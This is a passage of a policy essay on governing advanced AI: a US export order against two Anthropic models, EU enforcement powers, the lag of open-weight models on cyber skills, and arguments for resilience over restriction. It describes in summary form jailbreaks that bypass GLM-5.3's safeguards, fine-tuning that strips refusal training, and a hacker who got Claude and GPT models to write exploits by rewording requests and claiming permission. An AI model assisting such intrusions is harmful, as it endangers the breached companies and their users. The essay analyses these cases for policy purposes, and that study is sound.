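A typical letter might require a chipmaker to get a licence to supply a certain Chinese customer. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, a breadth that Just Security considers unprecedented. A company can apply for a licence, but Anthropic could hardly apply separately for each of its foreign users, so in practice the requirement amounted to a ban.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, report that the letter cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

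The second provision fits part of the government's concern, because a foreign intelligence service would have obvious uses for a model that finds and exploits software flaws. It is a much weaker basis for a rule covering a Canadian accountant. The best argument for such a broad rule is that an order naming only a few countries would have been easy to evade, since a Chinese or Russian agent can open an account under a Canadian name. But that argument would apply to almost anything sold online, and the regulation itself refers to particular countries.

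### Is using a model an export?

A developer can let foreigners use a model either by handing over its trained parameters, called weights, or by keeping the weights and answering requests over the internet, in which case only the requests and answers cross the border.

Export law applies fairly easily to a file of weights. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which is how the letter could cover Anthropic's foreign staff in America. The law is harder to apply to online access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud-computing companies have relied on that advice since, and it was still on the bureau's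 website in June 2026.

Another difficulty, according to the Mayer Brown lawyers, is that the law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one. They also note that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would have given BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The Mayer Brown lawyers take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill alone is weak evidence, since Congress sometimes passes a law merely to settle a doubt. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the power. This makes the June letter harder to defend.

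Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The directive's withdrawal on 30 June probably left the judge with little to decide. If so, the government's claim to that authority remains untested in court, and the government could make it again.

### Did the government single out Anthropic?

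Some observers suspected that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to reverse the decision. Before the letter arrived, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners under the executive order against companies in conflict with the administration. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why Commerce acted only against Anthropic.

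The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against that suspicion, because it shows that officials were worried about capable models from at least two companies. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already shown the government what the models could do, and officials had asked it to start with a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. It described this as a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process for later releases.

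The government sent Anthropic a legal order after its launch and OpenAI a request before its launch. Timing may partly explain the difference, because Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5's public safeguards only after its release. Without the government's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether politics also played a part.

OpenAI's arrangement was much easier on customers, who lost nothing they were already using in their work. OpenAI's August comparison of refusal rates already covered ordinary access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the restriction seems to have lasted no more than about six weeks. A government does far less damage by raising doubts about a model before its launch.

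A request has its own drawbacks. A customer whom OpenAI left out had no government order to challenge in court. No one published the standard officials used to judge the partners, or said whether officials could reject one. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but Anthropic's two newest models had by then been offline for two weeks.

### What became of the vetting framework?

The executive order was supposed to produce the repeatable process. The departments finished their framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials would discuss the framework with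 companies on 4 August.

The White House's testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it.

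Conner also asked whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters to Britain because AISI needs companies' consent to test their models. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so the framework evidently did not end all such sharing.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and publishing a detailed cyber test could help attackers. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as who makes the decision, how a company can dispute it and how long the government may take. A small developer that did not see the draft cannot prepare for these procedures.

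*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while officials keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes could improve the framework without revealing any test questions, although a 30-day window may not leave enough time for an extra assessor.

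In a voluntary White House accord signed on 29 September, six technology companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Standing rules and one-off orders

A standing rule applies to everyone who meets its criteria, and companies can read it before they act. Since January 2025, the United States and the European Union have adopted several such rules that affect advanced AI, and the rules differ widely in what they restrict.

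| Measure | What it restricts | Where the line falls | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive to Anthropic | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Two named models | In force 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| US control on model weights (ECCN 4E091) | Export of the weights of advanced closed models | 10^26 operations of training compute | Published January 2025, never enforced, removed November 2026 |
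| US rule on remote access to chips | Chips for data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries | About 750 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of computing power | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Sale of a model in the EU | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | Available since August 2026 |
| EU ban on certain sexual content | AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material | The kind of content | In force since 2 December 2026 |

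The control on model weights came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it had told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

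The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the instruction not to enforce it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies have to submit such rules to Congress, and BIS had not. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026. During those months, companies could not tell from the published rule what the government would do.

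Even if fully enforced, the control would not have addressed the government's concern about Fable 5, because it covered model weights, which foreign subscribers never receive. The United States therefore had no standing rule for a public model whose safeguard was in doubt. Just Security argued that private one-off directives might be the Commerce Department's only tool unless the government was willing to regulate AI safety more broadly.

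The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule shows that a standing control need not take years to introduce. BIS released it on 15 November and it took effect four days later, with public comments open until January 2027. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia or about 20 other places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

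This rule also extends export control to something people use over the internet, contrary to BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS has a stronger case than it had in June, because a physical chip crosses a border at some point. Companies can also calculate whether they exceed the limit and can object to the limit itself, whereas Anthropic had no published limit to check Fable 5 against.

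A one-off order still has advantages. Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak for a model with hundreds of millions of users and begins to sell it. The government would want to act that day, and a public explanation might teach more people how to use the jailbreak. The June order was fast and kept the technique out of public view.

But only the jailbreak technique needed to stay secret. The government could have announced in advance how serious a jailbreak must be before it orders a shutdown, and who would review that order. It could also have made the order expire after a week unless its own testers confirmed the danger. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could take the less drastic step of defining the models that concern it in technical terms and listing them in a temporary category of the export regulations, so that every developer would know which models were covered. When governments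 applied export controls to software in the past, notably to encryption, companies could at least read the rules.

### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The EU already has a version of the statutory process that Anthropic asked for. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers may have to give the testers access to the model and its source code.

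If the tests give good reason to fear a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require the developer to limit sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Before ordering these measures, the Commission may open talks with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in court.

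The procedure would have answered several of Anthropic's complaints, because the Commission has to give reasons when it demands access and the company has a chance to reply. It would probably also have been slower. Three weeks of questions and testing before any restriction would have been better for everyone in June if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, but the same delay could be very damaging if criminals had a universal jailbreak.

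The EU can also order a model off sale only in its own market, whereas Washington could shut Fable 5 down everywhere because Anthropic is an American company. If the Commission had ordered Fable 5 off sale, European companies would have lost a tool for finding their own flaws, while an attacker in another country could have kept using it against them. A European recall is therefore more useful against a model that harms its users or the people around them than against one that helps distant attackers. The threat of losing the European market may still persuade a developer to improve its safeguards for everyone.

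### Banning a use

Governments can also forbid particular uses of a model without restricting the model itself. The EU did this with its ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Officials enforcing the ban don't have to decide whether a model is among the most capable in the world, because small, old image generators can produce the forbidden images too.

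The approach works best when the forbidden result is easy to recognise and has no legitimate use. Child abuse material meets both conditions. Intimate imagery is a little harder, because the wrong may be the lack of consent, which an image generator cannot detect. Software exploits are harder still, because a ban on producing them would also stop the defenders who use Daybreak Red or Mythos 5.

For cyberattacks, the law can therefore apply only at a later step, when someone enters a computer without permission, which is already a crime in most countries. The executive order of 2 June directs the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to commit this crime. Prosecutors can bring these cases whichever model the attacker used, without restricting honest users. But prosecution comes after the damage and has little effect on attackers whose own government protects or employs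 them.

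## What is left of access limits once open models catch up?

Vetted access and government orders work only if someone can refuse a customer or switch a model off. Nobody can do either with an open-weight model, because users run their own copies. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a restricted one, keeping attackers away from the restricted one protects very little. The value of an access limit therefore depends on how long open models take to catch up and on what defenders do before then.

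### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests. The lag is the time between an open model's release and the release of the earliest closed model that did at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to an index of general ability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model by then, scored 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the difference in ability is large, if closed models have just improved quickly.

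Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. According to its *Open-weight models*, open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI put the average difference in scores in 2026 at 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate for any single model is rough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored five months earlier. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so it might have been level with GPT-5, released in August 2025, or with the best closed models of April 2026.

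The lag has mostly been longer on cyber skills. In July 2026 AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on its simulated networks. The easiest tasks were suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse on The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, than a model seven months older. The institute could not tell whether the open models stalled there because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

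Others have reached similar figures with different tests. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, based on 291 offensive cyber tasks.

| Source | What the tests covered | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of the leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
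| AISI, internal tests | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Because the tests differ, the table cannot show whether the cyber lag grew between July and October. It may have grown, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had greatly raised closed models' cyber performance in April. AISI had warned that its July result did not predict how soon open models would repeat that jump. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tuned its tools to maximise their performance.

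General benchmark scores are a poor guide to cyber skill. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But The Decoder reported that when the British and American testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it was far worse at exploiting them than the leading American models. It still did better than GLM-5.2.

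### GLM-5.3 and the end of a head start

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. If this is right, the head start Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners lasted less than five months.

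Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has a reason to describe a free rival as dangerous. But other testers agree on much of this. CAISI found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, though well below the strongest closed American models. In September it ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models too. Epoch's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. This raises some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 is as strong as Mythos Preview. It may well do the same kind of work, but less often or on easier targets.

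### What half a year is worth

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open model that is four months behind, and 2.8 times as long as one that is seven months behind. Limiting access to the newest models therefore keeps this extra ability from attackers for as long as the lag lasts.

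An attacker, though, only needs a model good enough for the target. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Investigators found his files on a computer he had taken over. His requests were often vague, but the models still found the exposed services, wrote the exploits and collected the data. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine. Uren gives no test results for that claim, but the models the hacker used were about seven months old when Uren wrote, which is roughly the lag that AISI measured.

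Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would let the attacker try many poorly defended companies, though they would not help with a step the model cannot do at all.

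Limits on the newest models therefore mainly protect organisations that are already hard to attack. Only the Astra models had solved AISI's hardened network by December 2026, so a company with similar defences gains from every month those models stay restricted. A school with old, unpatched servers gains much less, because the downloadable models may already be good enough to break into them.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

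A model's weights are files containing billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The European Commission can order a recall, which could stop a company from offering an open-weight model in Europe but could not remove the model from a criminal's hard drive. People who have copied the files can also build on them, so a full recall would have to reach products as well as files. For example, Anysphere, an American company, based its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi.

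The filters and account monitoring that protect a closed model are separate from its weights, so downloading an open model's weights does not provide these protections. A host can add its own filters, but a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that training carries over when they release the weights. But users can change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the answers they want. A few examples of the model complying with harmful requests can undo much of its training to refuse, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change.

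Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to alter the model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and none of these techniques worked on the Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison fairly describes what each product offers an attacker, but Anthropic chose the techniques and knows its own defences well.

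Closed models can be misused too, as the Addis Ababa case shows. The hacker told the models that he had permission to test the companies' systems. According to Uren, in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Closed models have an advantage over open ones only if the developer uses its control. After such a case, the developer can train better filters and close the account, neither of which Z.ai can do for someone running GLM-5.3 at home.

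Licences do not make up for the loss of access limits. A developer can forbid military or criminal use in a model's licence, but it rarely learns who breaks the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### Opening a model by degrees

Developers can't take back model weights once they release them, so they have to do most of their safety work beforehand. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe, instead of treating openness as good or bad in itself. A developer might first offer a model only through its own servers, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them once tests show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A small model would move through these stages quickly. Among the ten most downloaded text models on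 Hugging Face, they found that some were about 400 times as large as others, so a single rule for all open weights would make little sense.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The delay shows that Chinese open-weight developers also think about misuse. But others who tested the safeguards in September still found them easy to bypass.

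Tiered release has the same weakness as any voluntary standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If three developers hold back their weights and a fourth publishes a model of equal ability, the public gets the capability anyway, and the first three lose users. The approach therefore works best for a developer that is clearly ahead, because it decides when weights for a model that capable first become available.

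### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Another approach is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using several filters to remove documents about topics relevant to biological weapons from the training text, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models did poorly on questions about the removed topics, but on unrelated subjects they did as well as models trained on the unfiltered text.

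The researchers then tried to undo the filtering, as an attacker would, by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still resisted substantially, more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then received safety training. This is probably because ordinary safety training mostly hides knowledge the model still has, whereas an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to a filtered model.

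This is some of the best evidence that a developer can build a lasting safeguard into open weights, but it has clear limits. When the researchers put the missing information into the request, the filtered models could use it, so a model connected to a search engine might recover much of what it lacks. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remain in its training data. A determined group with the right documents could still retrain the model, so filtering is more useful against a novice who does not know which documents to look for.

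Filtering training data would also do much less to limit cyber capabilities. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning. A developer could filter out articles on how to write exploits, but a model that understands how memory works and can run programs could probably rediscover many of the techniques. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the model worse at programming, and programming is what most customers pay for.

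### Testing the worst version first

A developer can also modify a model as an attacker would and test how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI tried this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at tasks involved in creating biological threats, and another to solve hacking challenges. They then compared both with existing models.

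Even after this training, the models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Compared with the open-weight models already available, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the models.

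Testing an altered version of the model is the right approach for an open-weight release, because that is the version an attacker will use. A test of the ordinary model would mostly measure refusals that the attacker can remove. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it could only try the methods it knew in 2025. Somebody may later find a better way to train the same weights.

The baseline set by other open models also rises quickly. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141. Less than nine months later, Kimi K2.6 scored almost 152. A developer that now used Kimi K2.6 as its baseline could publish a far more capable model than gpt-oss and still report little added risk. A fixed standard, such as OpenAI's High threshold, would be a much harder test for a model like GLM-5.3, which can write exploits on its own.

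If a model fails a safety test, the developer can withhold the weights and sell access through its own servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models. But withholding the weights keeps outside researchers from studying the model's internals, and it protects the public only until someone else releases the weights of an equally capable model.

### Should anyone restrict open weights?

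The security argument is that a company that wrongly withholds a safe model can release it later, but a company that releases a dangerous model cannot take it back. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because earlier models were less capable. Defenders may also be unable to use the same tools quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

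The other side also argues that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A company under attack does not want to wait to be vetted or have a filter block its analysis of the attacker's code, and it may not want to send details of its network to an outside firm. The networking company Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, that look for flaws in code.

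Researchers need weights too. AISI warns about the risks of open release, but one of its teams depends on access to weights for its safety research. Open models also increase competition by giving customers an alternative to a few large suppliers, and their low prices help small firms and people in poorer countries. In its annual report, the software hosting site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

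Delangue's example shows that open models help capable defenders. Hugging Face employs AI engineers who could start using GLM-5.2 within hours, whereas Papadatos's hospital has nobody who could. Delangue and Papadatos disagree partly about which defenders matter most. The benefits to research and competition come mainly from the large majority of open models that are nowhere near a dangerous threshold. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for a handful of models a year, when they would be the first of their kind that anyone could download.

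### What governments have done

Governments have mostly left open-weight models alone. The US testing framework of August 2026 covers proprietary American models with the most advanced cyber skills but not American open-weight models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, based on American press accounts. Officials might later review an open model if its abilities improved sharply.

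Exempting open-weight models is strange from a security point of view, since the models that nobody can withdraw get the least scrutiny before release. The practical defence is that American open-weight models have been well behind closed ones, so testing them would probably find little new, and that a voluntary American framework would not reach Z.ai or Moonshot. But the exemption will be hard to justify if an American company releases an open-weight model that can do what Mythos Preview did.

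The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put their developers on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Zhou instead describes procurement bans, support for American open models and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November officials were considering requiring companies to disclose publicly their use of Chinese models. Two House committee chairmen had also written to firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash about their use of these models.

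Some of these measures could lengthen the lag. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and Anthropic says it has seen such attempts against Claude. In October it stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning. If distillation explains part of how open models catch up, this could delay them longer than another round of vetting would, but nobody has shown how much it explains. The new chip rule has a similar aim. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a step to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models. Neither measure affects GLM-5.3, which people have already downloaded.

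China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and include little on testing for dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers both kinds. Developers can hardly monitor open models after release, so under the code they should concentrate on safeguards beforehand and on telling users about the risks.

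### The argument for resilience

If restriction gains only a few months, how people use those months matters more than the restriction itself. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this case in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify unusually strong government action.

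They begin with what nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability in few hands, can achieve. The methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals catch up within months. To delay them for longer, a government would have to restrict open weights, then perhaps ordinary paid access, and then what researchers may publish. Each step would be more intrusive than the last. These restrictions could all fail at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, and the damage would be worst in a society that had relied on them and made no other preparations.

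Resilience means the ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. They also want rewards for people who report flaws in software from outside the big technology companies. In biology, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would protect people whether an attacker used a textbook or a chatbot, and they would keep working after the next open model came out.

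Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release can help if it gives defenders time, and that restricting access may be useful in the short run. They differ from supporters of nonproliferation mainly about what to do when that time runs out. Kapoor and Narayanan would accept that the capability has spread, while someone who relies on nonproliferation would have to ask for stronger controls.

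### Free bug-finding tools as a precedent

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is automated bug-finding. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out what value would make the program reach a particular line. Both methods have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download the tools for free. Attackers and defenders both had them, but defenders could also see their own source code and test a program before selling it. The tools became a standard part of software security.

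They admit that earlier changes were painful. In the early years of the internet, worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Better browsers, automated testing, quicker patching and rewards for reporting bugs eventually reduced the harm, without any government restricting access to computers.

The precedent is good evidence that a free tool for finding flaws can help defenders more than attackers, but weaker evidence about models that also exploit those flaws. A fuzzer typically gives its user a crash and an input that caused it. Turning that into a break-in used to take an expert days or weeks, and the shortage of such experts protected many people who never fixed their software. GLM-5.3 can do much of that work itself. The earlier tools also became useful over decades, whereas models got much better at writing exploits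 in a few months.

An experiment by Epoch AI shows how open models can weaken patching, the most important form of resilience in software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches the browser's roughly 200 million users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave these published fixes to GLM-5.3. The model worked out what each fix was for and built an attack on the version people were still using. Users could have lost passwords and private files just by opening a malicious page. The model succeeded against six recent releases, at about $1,000 each.

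The result counts against open release, since the model that did this is free and its refusals are easy to bypass. But it also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because no access limit can now take GLM-5.3 away and Mozilla can still change its own procedures. Mozilla could keep security fixes private until the update is ready, though outsiders could then no longer check the hidden code. It could also send updates out faster, but a rushed update may break something.

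### Who is paying for it?

Most new funding for defence has come from AI companies, largely as subsidised access to their own models. In June OpenAI also began Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

Governments have offered more advice than money. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned organisations that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. A small hospital still has to find the staff to act on that warning. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. When they wrote, members of Congress had asked for better coordination on cyber risks, but only in a letter.

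They explain that this happens because resilience requires money from Congress, cooperation from agencies, and changes at thousands of hospitals, schools and companies. American government has become slow at all of this, whereas an order to an AI company needs only the president's officials. Such an order also puts the burden on the firms that created the risk, which many people find fair.

The proposal's biggest practical weakness is that telling governments repairs are better than restrictions changes little if they will not pay for the repairs. Resilience also moves the cost from AI developers to taxpayers and to organisations that never asked for the new models. A levy on developers could answer both objections by raising money for hospitals and software maintainers without restricting what anyone may release. However, it would be hard to collect from a foreign company that gives its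 model away.

### Does the argument hold for biology?

Recovery is a much weaker defence in biology than in software, so more depends on preventing biological attacks. Once Microsoft has written a patch, it can send it to hundreds of millions of computers, and a company that loses its data can often restore a backup. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and distribute, and deaths in the meantime cannot be reversed.

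There are better places than the model to prevent a biological attack, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, however good the instructions are. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening works whether the design came from a closed model, an open one or a journal. It is also a form of access control, applied to a physical product instead of a file. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI lacks a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, but biological weapons have several. Screening still depends on wide participation, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another that doesn't screen.

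The laboratory trial with 153 novices supports the view that the practical steps are hard, since almost everyone failed with or without AI. The trial used models from mid-2025, and by April 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's general index than the leading closed models of that period. So people can probably now download a model about as helpful as the ones those novices used, though a general score doesn't prove equal skill in biology. The trial is much weaker evidence about the closed models of late 2026, which open models may match within a year.

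Limits on model access are therefore more useful in biology than in cybersecurity. A successful biological attack could do far more harm than a cyberattack, and society has fewer ways to repair the damage. Developers of open-weight models could also filter much of the dangerous biological knowledge out of their training data now, without making the models much worse for most users, while governments make DNA screening harder to avoid. In cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 is already in circulation, another month of restriction helps a hospital only if someone uses that time to fix the hospital's computers.

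## What would it mean to rely less on a dangerous capability?

People can try to need a dangerous capability less, whereas restricting access and building resilience both assume that they will keep using it. A state can give the capability a smaller role in its security policy, a user can avoid depending on a supplier that may be cut off, and an industry can replace a hazardous input with a safer one that does the same job. Governments have decades of experience with the first and third of these approaches, mostly from nuclear policy. For AI, nobody seems to have developed reduced reliance into a general norm or tested it directly, so most of the evidence comes from disputes and experiments about other questions.

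### A smaller role for nuclear weapons

In May 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five nuclear powers it recognises, agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. One was "a diminishing role for nuclear weapons in security policies". The members wanted to make nuclear war less likely and the weapons easier to eliminate later. Counting warheads was not enough, because a country can scrap thousands of old ones and still plan to use the rest in as many situations as before.

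A state can rely less on its nuclear weapons by promising not to use them against certain countries, or by giving some of their tasks to conventional forces. In 2010 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that had none and were meeting their nonproliferation obligations. In 2018 it said it might consider using them after a severe non-nuclear attack, for example on infrastructure.

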